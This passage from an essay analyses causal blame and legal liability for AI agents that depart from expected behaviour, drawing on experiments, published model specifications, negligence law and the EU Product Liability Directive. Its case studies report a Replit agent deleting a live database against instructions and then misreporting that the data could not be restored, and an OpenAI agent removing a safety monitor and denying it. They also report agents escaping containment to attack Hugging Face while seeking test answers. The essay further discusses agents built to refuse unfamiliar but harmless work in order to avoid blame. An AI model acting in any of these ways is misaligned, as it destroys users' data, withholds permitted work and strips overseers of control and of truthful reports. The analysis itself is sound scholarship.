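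Ordinary causal judgments also seem to depend on what would have happened by default. *Contextual dependence of the Knobe effect* (Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips, 2024) used stories in which all the characters were human and pursued their own ends, knowing that their action would have a side effect on others but not caring. The stories varied whether the side effect was good or bad, whether the action broke a norm, and whether doing nothing would have turned out well or badly. When doing nothing would have turned out well, norm-breakers were seen as more of a cause of bad side effects than of good ones. When doing nothing would have turned out badly, people who kept the norm were seen as more of a cause of good side effects.

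Switching off life support shows how hard it can be to choose a baseline. It ends a life if the baseline is continued treatment, but only stops delaying a death if the baseline is the illness taking its course. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. People approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's, but the gap disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support. Perhaps people hold an AI more strictly to the baseline of continued treatment. A general objection to machines taking action can't be the reason, because the gap also disappeared for active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection. Doubts about the AI's competence explained part of the gap.

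### Refusing, asking, conforming and departing

A developer has to decide what an agent will do when its instructions don't cover a situation. Suppose an operator's agent has to free up space on a nearly full server and finds a large folder it can't identify. It could refuse to touch the folder, ask an engineer, delete it as staff usually do with such folders, or decide for itself to compress it and move it to another server. Any of these could go wrong. The predictions in the table are inferences from the experiments, most of which did not involve AI agents.

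| Default behaviour | Norm it keeps | Norm it may break | Whom people would probably blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | The rule against damaging data | The instruction to free up space | The agent and its developer, or the user if the request was improper |
| Asking first | The rule that a human approves risky steps | The expectation that the agent works unaided | The engineer who approved the step or never replied |
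| Taking the usual route | Custom | A written rule that staff ignore | Whoever else behaved abnormally, or the developer if the custom broke a rule |
| Acting on its own judgment | The purpose of the task, if it judges well | Custom, and perhaps an instruction | The agent and its developer |

If the agent refuses, the server may fill up and stop taking bookings. Clarke and colleagues' drivers suggest that people will see the refusal as a cause if clearing space was the agent's job. If the agent reported the problem and the engineer ignored the report, the refusal and the engineer's inaction were both necessary for the outage. Under Icard and colleagues' formula, the agent then scores much higher than the engineer if only the refusal is abnormal. The engineer scores much higher if everyone expects agents to leave unidentified folders alone and the engineer was supposed to respond.

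A refusal may also be acceptable because of what the agent refused to do. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* summarises research in which people allowed both human and machine nurses to disobey orders that might violate a patient's autonomy, but allowed only human nurses to decide to medicate a patient by force. These results concern what people permit, not whom they blame, and a nurse protecting a patient has a much stronger reason to refuse than an agent asked to tidy a server.

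When an agent asks first, a human decision comes between its plan and the result. Approving an action seems to make a person responsible for it, as it did for the nurse who authorised the hospital AI's decisions, but that study did not compare an AI that asks with one that acts without asking. If the engineer never replies and the server fills up, people might cite the engineer's silence or the agent's waiting as the cause, depending on how urgent the problem looked.

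Following custom should protect an AI agent from blame most when custom and rules agree. The closest thing to a direct test of this prediction is Meier and colleagues' finding that people blamed machines less when the machines followed a norm. None of these studies tested whether custom alone would excuse an AI agent. Tesla's recall over rolling stops suggests that custom may not excuse the developer.

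The evidence on agents that use their own judgment comes mainly from Carro and Lagnado's bank studies, where participants rated the AI as much more of a cause than the man who had only asked it for money. But that AI had chosen to commit a crime, while an agent that moves a folder to a safer place, and so breaks a program that needed it, has violated at most a custom. People might treat that as an honest mistake, or they might ask why the agent didn't leave the folder alone, since that alternative is so easy to imagine.

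People may also judge the choice of a default more strictly than the behaviour itself. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults the runaway train case. For both a repairman and a robot, 71.1 per cent thought it permissible to divert the train. The figure fell to 61.8 per cent when the text added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and was 62.9 per cent when the question was whether it was permissible for the engineers to program it to divert the train. Chen and Xie had expected stricter standards for programmers, who have time to reflect, whereas a repairman must decide at once. The study did not measure blame, but a default of intervening might look worse once people notice that somebody chose it in advance.

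### Defaults chosen to avoid blame

A developer who took these findings as advice might build an agent that refuses anything unusual and asks about everything else. Users could then be worse off, even if they complained less about disasters. Suppose a task takes a person two hours by hand, and an agent does it instantly but one time in a hundred causes damage that takes 100 hours to repair. Users lose an average of one hour per task if the agent acts and two if it refuses. But the rare disaster has an obvious culprit, while the hours lost to refusals are spread across many people, few of whom will imagine what a more willing agent would have done.

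Asking the user first can be better than acting or refusing. If asking takes six minutes and the user catches nine mistakes out of ten, the average time lost falls to 0.2 hours. But a user who has to approve hundreds of steps may stop reading them. If that user catches only one mistake in ten, the average time lost is one hour, the same as if the agent had never asked. The developer still benefits, because people will tend to blame the user who clicked "approve".

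Avoiding blame and serving users often require the same behaviour, because norms let people rely on one another. An engineer may have set up backups assuming that nobody moves folders, just as a driver may assume that the car ahead will roll through a stop sign. An agent that departs from the norm because another action looks better can therefore cause harm it had no way to foresee. If it asks before moving a folder, it may learn what the folder is for.

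This justifies caution about actions that are hard to reverse or that other people depend on, but not refusing a harmless request because it is unfamiliar. It also assumes that people know what to expect. People assign little blame for refusing partly because they see no duty to help, and that can change. If a company tells its customers that an agent will copy any database in danger, an agent that ignores a failing disk is like the gardener, who had a duty to act, rather than the stranger, who had none.

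## How developers set expectations

A developer can change what counts as a departure from expected behaviour in two ways. It can publish rules for its AI agent, which creates a prescriptive norm. A deletion that people might have put down to bad luck then breaks a rule. It can also report how often the agent does something, which gives people a statistical norm to replace their guesses. The two norms may conflict, as when a developer promises that its agent asks before deleting data but reports that it sometimes doesn't.

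### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Developers publish behaviour specifications, documents that set out how they want their models to behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Both companies leave much of a model's behaviour to defaults that other parties can change.

OpenAI gives every rule in the Model Spec a level of authority. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) reserved the top two levels, "root" and "system", for OpenAI itself. Operators, whom OpenAI calls "developers", come next, followed by users. Only an explicit instruction can override some defaults, but hints can override the weakest ones, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the result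 as a relatively small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults. OpenAI replaced the 2025 version on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

When a developer lets others change an agent's default behaviour, a departure from that default may be theirs rather than the agent's. Suppose an agent asks before deleting anything unless told not to, and the booking company's engineer turned the questions off to save time. If the agent then deletes the database without asking, it is following instructions, and the engineer's setting is what was abnormal. The October 2026 update makes such cases more likely, because OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change,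 although he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to behave conventionally unless there is reason not to. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI has added a default of following relevant social norms. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to keep a very strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways, even if its own ethical reasoning reaches an unusual conclusion.

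An agent can break a rule by doing what it usually does. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's new Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. Paying such a bill without asking would break that rule, even though the agent normally pays without asking.

When a departure seems justified, both companies prefer the model to speak up rather than act on its own. OpenAI wants it to point out consequences the user has overlooked, for instance before the user sends an angry email, but not to treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns or decline to take part rather than try to steer the outcome, so an agent that came across a failing disk would report it. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI also told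 the model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. The experiments on omissions suggest that this won't always protect an agent from blame, since people readily see a failure to act as a cause when acting was somebody's job.

Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what someone asked it to do. Participants in the bank robbery studies seemed to think similarly, rating the AI as more of a cause when it chose to hack the bank than when Brown ordered it to.

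The two documents differ in how precisely an outsider can identify a breach. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. If a developer promises only that its agent has good judgment, a customer who thinks the agent should have asked first and one who thinks it should have proceeded without asking can each accuse it of falling short. OpenAI also relies on judgment to some extent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need it in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The lost database is a difficult case because the agent seems to have thought it was deleting test files, which it might not have needed to ask about.

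A published rule can influence only people who know about it, and few of the booking company's customers will have read either document. They might learn of the rule from news coverage after something goes wrong. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. KIberblick reports that under the new Spec, models should not circumvent monitoring. Someone who reads both articles will see the agent's behaviour as a breach of OpenAI's own standard, although that version came after the incident.

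Publishing the Spec might also make ignorance a weaker excuse. Kirfel and Phillips found that breaking a norm has less effect on causal judgments when the person didn't know about it. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, so people may be less willing to excuse an agent's ignorance of a rule in the Spec than its ignorance of a company policy nobody gave it.

### How often a model falls short

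Neither company says that its models always comply. Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and OpenAI used almost the same words in 2025. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and promises to be open about the discrepancies, for example in its system cards, which are reports published alongside a model that describe how it behaved in tests. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced early results from measuring how well its models followed the Spec across a broad range of scenarios.

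Developers often report unwanted behaviour as a rate, the share of repeated test runs in which it occurred. Suppose a system card reports that an agent deleted data without asking in 2 of 1,000 test runs. An operator who gives the agent 5,000 similar tasks a month should expect about ten such deletions. But a deletion would still be rare on any one task, so the reported rate would do little to make deletions seem normal.

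The figure would do more to change what people think the operator could have foreseen, and foreseeability matters in Malle and colleagues' theory of blame. An engineer who read the system card and still left the permission in place would have a weaker excuse than one who never saw any figures.

Rates from tests can also mislead. Developers design some tests to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that fails them often may seldom behave badly in ordinary work. A low rate on simple tasks might not predict how an agent behaves with access to a company's live servers. Even when a rate is accurate, people may still assign blame, as their judgments of the faulty vending machine lever suggest.

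### Radiologists and error rates

Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran an experiment in which some participants learned an AI system's error rate before deciding whether a radiologist was liable for missing a problem on a scan (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits over missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or a missed abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the others, an AI system had either found the problem or missed it too, and some of these versions included the system's error rate.

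The table gives the results that Brown University reports for the brain scan.

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Over 56 per cent |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50 per cent |
| The AI also missed the bleeding, and its error rate | About 33 per cent |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75 per cent |

The radiologist missed the bleeding in every case, but jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had detected it. Tobia and colleagues similarly found that people judged doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI system's advice. Jurors may have thought that a careful radiologist would not contradict the AI. The AI's success also showed that the bleeding could be detected, which is a reasonable basis for thinking the radiologist should have seen it.

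Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and expect it to get everything right, so learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. This would fit the idea that people hold machines to a standard of perfection, but it doesn't easily explain the drop from 50 to 33 per cent, because the radiologist in those versions agreed with the AI. Participants there had learned the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. If the rate they saw was low, it may have reassured them that the AI's all-clear was good evidence and that the radiologist had made an understandable mistake.

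Participants decided only whether the radiologist was liable, so the experiment also can't show whether they shifted responsibility to the AI's developer or concluded that nobody was at fault. They learned the error rate while judging the case, whereas a developer's notice reaches users before anything has happened.

A follow-up study found that the radiologist's procedure also affected blame. This time the AI had always flagged the scan and the radiologist had always overruled it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent of jurors found the radiologist at fault after a single review of the scan, but only 53 per cent did after two reviews. The second review did not help the patient, but jurors presumably took it as a sign of care. A developer could tell users how to check an agent's work, so that those who followed the procedure could cite it as evidence of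 care. But the checks would take time, which matters to people who bought the agent to save time. Attitudes may also change. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Bernstein as saying that perceptions of AI, and their effect on human liability, are "evolving quickly".

### Warnings and claims of autonomy

A notice that an agent "can make mistakes" contains neither an error rate nor a procedure, so the radiology results are weak evidence about its effect. The evidence from other experiments is indirect and mixed. In Kirfel and Lagnado's parking story, participants judged the man who parked only on the Friday to be more of a cause than the man who parked daily, but only when a sign warned about the delivery truck. A warning might therefore draw attention to someone who goes ahead despite it, particularly if that person could have foreseen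 the outcome.

In the bank robbery studies, by contrast, people did not seem to blame Brown much for going shopping when the developer expected him to supervise the AI. But no user would think to watch for a bank robbery, whereas an engineer who reads that an agent can make mistakes might well think of deleted files. A general warning could therefore matter more in the database case.

Developers also shape expectations when they advertise what an agent can do alone. In Dawtry and Callan's accident reports, people placed more blame on an "autonomous robot" than on a "machine", though an advertisement read months earlier might have less effect. Still, a company that sells its product as an autonomous engineer and then attributes a loss to inadequate supervision gives people two incompatible ideas of what was normal.

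### Three notices for one database

The causal models predict how a notice would change judgments about the lost database. To include the developer, suppose the developer could have built in a block on unapproved deletions but didn't. The loss then required the agent's command, the engineer's old permission and the absence of a block.

In the first version, the developer publishes no notice. In the second, it tells customers that the agent can make mistakes and that they should check its work. In the third, it promises that the agent will never delete data without asking. The agent, the engineer and the developer otherwise do the same things in all three.

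The formula of Icard and colleagues extends to three necessary factors. Each party's score is one minus the normality of its own contribution, plus the product of all three normalities. The normality values used here are invented. Without a notice, the deletion gets 0.5, because people may disagree about whether an agent should ask first, and the engineer's permission and the developer's missing block each get 0.8. The warning lowers the permission to 0.5, because it gave the engineer a reason to review it. The promise lowers the deletion to 0.1, and also the missing block, because a developer that makes such a promise should make sure it holds.

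| Notice | Predicted score, agent | Predicted score, engineer | Predicted score, developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| "Can make mistakes" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| "Never deletes without asking" | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

For the engineer who received the warning, the calculation is 1 − 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.70. The warning makes the engineer look worse and both the agent and the developer look better. The promise does the reverse, leaving the engineer with almost no responsibility.

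Quillien's correlation measure ranks the parties in the same order as Icard and colleagues' model for each notice, so the two agree about who would seem the main cause. But Icard and colleagues' model predicts that the agent would seem more of a cause with a promise than without a notice, and Quillien's measure predicts the opposite. It gives the agent 0.69 without a notice and only 0.27 with the promise, because the promise makes both the agent's breach and the developer's omission abnormal. Two library thieves received higher ratings than two honest borrowers, which favours Icard and colleagues' prediction.

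These predictions are about causation, and people may divide blame differently. Many who regard the agent as a cause may not think that software can deserve blame, but they can hold the developer to its promise. If the developer gave only a warning, some of the agent's share of the blame might shift to the booking company, just as the jurors increased the victim's share once they learned that an AI can't legally be at fault.

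Actual notices may also combine a promise with a disclaimer, as OpenAI does when it publishes its Spec and adds that its models don't fully follow it. If people think the disclaimer should have made the engineer more careful, the permission's normality might fall to 0.5 even with the promise in place. The engineer's score would then be about 0.5 instead of 0.21, while the agent's and the developer's would hardly change. So adding a disclaimer might not reduce the developer's responsibility much, but it could still increase the engineer's.

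### Whether to be specific

The vague warning best protects a developer's reputation after a single accident, with the lowest score in the table. A specific promise makes each breach look worse and may become evidence in court, but it can still reduce total blame if it leads the developer to prevent more accidents. Suppose an agent deletes data without approval ten times a year, and a developer who promises to prevent this builds a block that fails once a year. Even if the remaining deletion attracts three times as much blame, the total falls from ten units to three, and customers lose far less data.

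The vague warning also gives the engineer no practical way to prevent a loss, because nobody can check everything an agent does without giving up most of the benefit of having it. A more specific notice could say that the agent can delete anything its account has access to, and that customers should withdraw permissions it doesn't need. This would also shift responsibility to the engineer, but the engineer would know how to prevent the loss, so the shift would be easier to defend.

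Detailed rules bring a different risk, because the more rules a developer publishes, the more likely it is that an agent involved in an accident also broke an unrelated one. Breaking a rule about tone might make an agent seem more of a cause of a lost database, as the missing green cap did for Güver and Kneer's smoker. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026 so that style could adapt to what people prefer. The change may also reduce irrelevant breaches.

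Developers can change the norms they write. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) had a single "platform" level where the October version has "root" and "system", and a year later OpenAI moved the principle on side effects. There is no sign that it made either change to avoid blame. But a developer whose agents kept deleting data could drop the rule against it, and the next deletion would no longer break the developer's rules. Customers who had relied on the old rule would probably still think the agent had behaved abnormally, since people don't revise their expectations each time a company edits a document.

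Dated versions are a partial remedy, because they let people judge an agent by the rules in force when it acted. KIberblick notes that OpenAI keeps the Spec in an open repository with a change log. However, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the public version might leave out some details, though it maintained that this version was fully consistent with the behaviour the company intended. Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the company may give Claude supplementary guidelines on particular subjects, such as cybersecurity requests, but that these should never conflict with the constitution.

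The case for publishing detailed rules is stronger than these objections, mainly because people need to know what an agent will do before they can plan around it. OpenAI gives a similar reason for writing defaults. It argues that working out the right behaviour from general principles on the fly, though possible in theory, is impractical and makes a model less predictable. An engineer who knows whether an agent asks before deleting data can decide whether to leave it unsupervised or withdraw its permission to delete. Without a rule, the engineer has to guess, and will learn what the agent normally does only after it has deleted the data.

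Published rules also help people find the right remedy. If the agent broke its developer's rule, the developer needs to train it better or add a safeguard that blocks the action. If the rule allowed the deletion, the agent worked as intended and the rule needs changing, as when Tesla had to change software that let its cars roll through stop signs. People can also object to a bad rule before it does any harm, and Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new Spec. An agent trained on unpublished rules also has norms, but only its developer can tell when it has broken them.

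## Legal accountability when an AI agent departs from what was expected

When an AI agent contributes to a loss and the parties can't agree on who should pay, a court may have to decide. Like the people in the experiments, the court will compare what happened with some idea of what should have happened. The agent itself can't be liable, so its behaviour matters mainly as evidence about the developer, operator or user.

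### Reasonable care and the custom of an industry

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed a duty. Defendants often argue that everyone else in their business does the same. The American judge Learned Hand (1932) considered when that argument should succeed in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank a barge from each tow. A radio forecast had predicted worsening weather, and Hand concluded that prudent masters who heard it would have taken shelter. But the only radio receivers on board were the masters' own, which didn't work.

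In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though only one company on the coast supplied them to its tugs. The owner was no more careless than most of its competitors. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but thought that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful new devices. A developer whose agent deletes data without asking therefore can't rely on other agents doing the same. The developer's position would be worse if even one competitor had built a cheap and reliable way to block such deletions.

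The loss of the barges also had joint causes. The barges leaked, their pumps failed, and Hand thought that sound barges would probably have survived the gale. The court upheld a decree that made each tug and barge jointly liable to the owners of the lost coal, and each tug liable for half the damages for its barge. In the experiments on causal judgment, one party's breach made the other seem less of a cause, but here neither party could escape liability by pointing to the other's failings.

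Hand later offered a test of which precautions are reasonable, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L

In the earlier example, the agent causes damage in one task out of a hundred, and each repair takes 100 hours. Asking the user first takes six minutes, or 0.1 hours. If the user catches nine mistakes in ten, asking saves an average of 0.9 hours of repair per task, so an agent that doesn't ask falls short of the standard. If a tired user catches only one in ten, asking saves just 0.1 hours, the same time it takes to ask, so it has no net benefit under the test. A developer that adds a stream of prompts nobody reads has therefore done little to show reasonable care.

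### The safety people are entitled to expect

Even a careful manufacturer can be liable for a defective product. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble says that courts should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

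Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products from after that date, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

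What people are "entitled to expect" is a prescriptive norm, so frequent failures by coding agents would not by themselves lower the standard. According to the preamble to the EU's Product Liability Directive, courts should consider the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than what a particular person expected. The preamble also states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that an agent "can make mistakes" might reduce the blame people place on its developer, but it would not be enough to avoid liability. How a company presents a product also matters, so advertising an agent as fit to work unsupervised could raise the standard it has to meet.

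The preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. In the bank robbery experiments, an AI's choice of a crime nobody had asked for shifted most of the causal responsibility away from its user, but under the Directive, similar unexpected behaviour would not shift responsibility away from the manufacturer.

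Developers have a defence if they can prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. For example, a developer might argue that nobody could have discovered that its agent would mistake one database for test data. The injured person might reply that the defect was a general tendency to delete things based on guesses, which any developer could have found by testing. The outcome could depend on which description of the defect the court accepts.

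An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is hard when the product is a large AI model. The Directive therefore requires courts to presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

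A third party's mistake matters less to a manufacturer's liability than it does to ordinary causal judgment. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, although the injured person's fault may. So if an agent's defect and a stranger's carelessness together injured someone, the manufacturer could owe that person full compensation and then try to recover part of it from the stranger.

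The Directive would not help the booking company that lost its database, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent wiped their family photographs could claim, unless they could recover them for free. A business has to rely on other grounds, such as negligence or its contract with the supplier, and software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability.

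### Common sense in legal causation

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that judges largely use the same causal concepts as everyone else, and are right to. In their view, a free and deliberate human act or an abnormal coincidence can prevent an earlier wrongdoer from counting as the cause. In one of their examples, someone who drops a lit cigarette in bracken has caused the forest fire if an ordinary breeze spreads the flames. But if the flames are dying when somebody else deliberately pours petrol on them, that second person has caused the fire.

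A deletion by an AI agent is hard to place in this scheme. The agent chose the command, which makes it a little like the person with the petrol, but Hart and Honoré were writing about free human acts. A judge might instead treat the deletion as an event and consider how abnormal it was. When few people had used coding agents, an engineer who left an old permission in place could have called the deletion a freak accident. Such deletions have since made the news several times, so another one looks more like the breeze, which a careful person allows for.

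Later scholars, including Richard Wright and Jane Stapleton, wanted courts to separate two questions that Hart and Honoré's approach tends to merge. One is the factual question of whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm. The other is how far liability should extend, which depends on the purpose of the law. A judge who calls the agent "the real cause" might be answering the second question while appearing to answer the first. The experiments support Hart and Honoré's claim that ordinary people pick out abnormal events as causes, but they don't show that judges should do the same.

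### Reasonable people and reasonable machines

Some legal scholars have proposed judging an AI system's behaviour directly, as courts judge a person's. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott argued that a manufacturer that can show its autonomous system is safer than a person should be liable only when the system acts in a way that would be negligent for a person. He expected that courts would eventually judge people against machines instead. The experiments in which participants judged doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI system's advice suggest that public opinion could move the same way.

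Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) also favour objective standards, on the grounds that AI systems have no intentions for a court to examine. They argue that a company should not owe less care because it uses an AI agent instead of a human worker. On this view, if a human clerk had to confirm a deletion, the company would be answerable for an agent that deleted without confirming. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), goes further and argues that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law. It also argues that the law could give agents duties without giving them rights.

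Judges and juries already know how to apply a human standard, but AI agents fail in unfamiliar ways. Suppose that human engineers wrongly delete a live database in 10 of every 100,000 clean-up jobs, and that an agent does so in only 4, but three of those four mistakes are ones no competent engineer would make. Courts usually judge negligence one act at a time, and at least three of the agent's deletions fell below the human standard. The developer could therefore have to pay damages even though the agent is safer overall than the engineers it replaced.

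Comparing the agent with a reasonable AI system would avoid that result. But if "reasonable" means what good agents currently do, a weakness they all share is not a breach, and the people it harms cannot recover damages for negligence. Hand's reasoning about the tugs applies here too, since a whole industry may be slow to adopt a precaution. The Directive is more lenient to manufacturers in one respect, because a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market.

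Whichever standard a court used, the developer, operator or user would have to pay. It may be simpler to ask what each of them should have done about an agent that sometimes behaves this way. But a developer who tested well and an operator who set sensible limits might both have acted reasonably, leaving the victim with a loss and no negligent party. The argument for judging the agent's act directly is strongest in such cases, provided that somebody is held liable for it.

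### A chatbot, a coding agent and a car

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

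Air Canada blamed Moffatt for not following the proper procedure and said the correct information was on its website. It also argued that it wasn't liable for what a chatbot told people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was for the difference in fares and the rest for interest and fees.

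So Rivers found that the airline's own conduct was the breach, and he never had to decide whether a chatbot can be careless. The decision has limited weight because a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information. But an operator that let an agent issue refunds or delete bookings would have at least as much trouble arguing that the agent was a separate party. Rivers's point about checking also counts against businesses that expect customers to verify what an AI system tells them.

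A coding agent broke a much more explicit norm in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with an agent made by Replit and had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin criticised the agent for ignoring his instruction and Replit for making that possible.

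Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Amazon had blamed a user's access settings for its own outage. Replit could similarly have pointed out that Lemkin had let an experimental tool work on live data, but it accepted responsibility for the missing safeguard. No court decided who was at fault, so the incident set no precedent. Still, Replit's remedy shows why the agent's disobedience was only part of the explanation. The deletion would not have happened if the agent had obeyed, but separate databases would also protect against misunderstandings and software bugs.

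In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the fault between the driver and Tesla. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone, and as he reached for it the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

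Tesla said McGee was the only cause. He was speeding, he wasn't looking at the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family didn't deny that McGee was at fault. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it elsewhere, and had encouraged people to trust it too much. McGee had broken the ordinary rules of driving, but on this argument Tesla had also broken a norm about how to limit and describe a product.

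In August 2025 the jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at about 129 million dollars, including about 43 million from Tesla, and added 200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

Autopilot is simpler than an AI agent, but the verdict bears on how people assign blame when software and a person both fail. The jurors could not assign the software its own share of blame, so anything they held against Autopilot had to count against Tesla. They also blamed Tesla even though its part in the crash took place years earlier and far from the scene. The press had focused on the driver after the first fatal Autopilot crash, but these jurors heard weeks of evidence about the design.

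The split mattered because Florida law generally limits each party's liability to its own share of the fault. Under the EU Directive, if a court found the car defective, McGee's conduct would not have reduced what Tesla owed the two victims, however glaring his mistake, because he was a third party. Tesla could have owed them the full 129 million dollars rather than 43 million, and would then have had to seek McGee's share from him.

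### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of experimental models, agents running on them escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to a test, and that they had accessed five customer datasets.

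In a report in August, OpenAI described models bypassing the controls meant to isolate them, which makes the models' behaviour the abnormal event. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the image of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It says the cause was OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said at a press conference that he rejected the idea of passing "the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

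The attack seems to have needed both the agents' behaviour and the weak containment, so the dispute is again about which to single out. California's case depends partly on showing that escapes were common. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. If agents often escape, another escape is less surprising, and continuing to test them in the same way is harder to excuse.

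Invented numbers in Icard and colleagues' formula illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose people first regard the breakout as very abnormal (0.1) and the testing arrangements as normal (0.8). The agents then score 0.98 and OpenAI 0.28. If the list of earlier incidents raises the normality of a breakout to 0.5 and lowers that of the testing to 0.1, the agents score 0.55 and OpenAI 0.95. A history of similar incidents could therefore reverse the ranking without any new fact about the attack itself.

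According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. His first point is much like the tug owner's argument. If all the labs have trouble containing their agents, that is evidence that the problem is difficult, and a court may take it into account. But it would not excuse a lab that kept running dangerous tests without an affordable precaution, just as the scarcity of radios did not excuse the tug owner.

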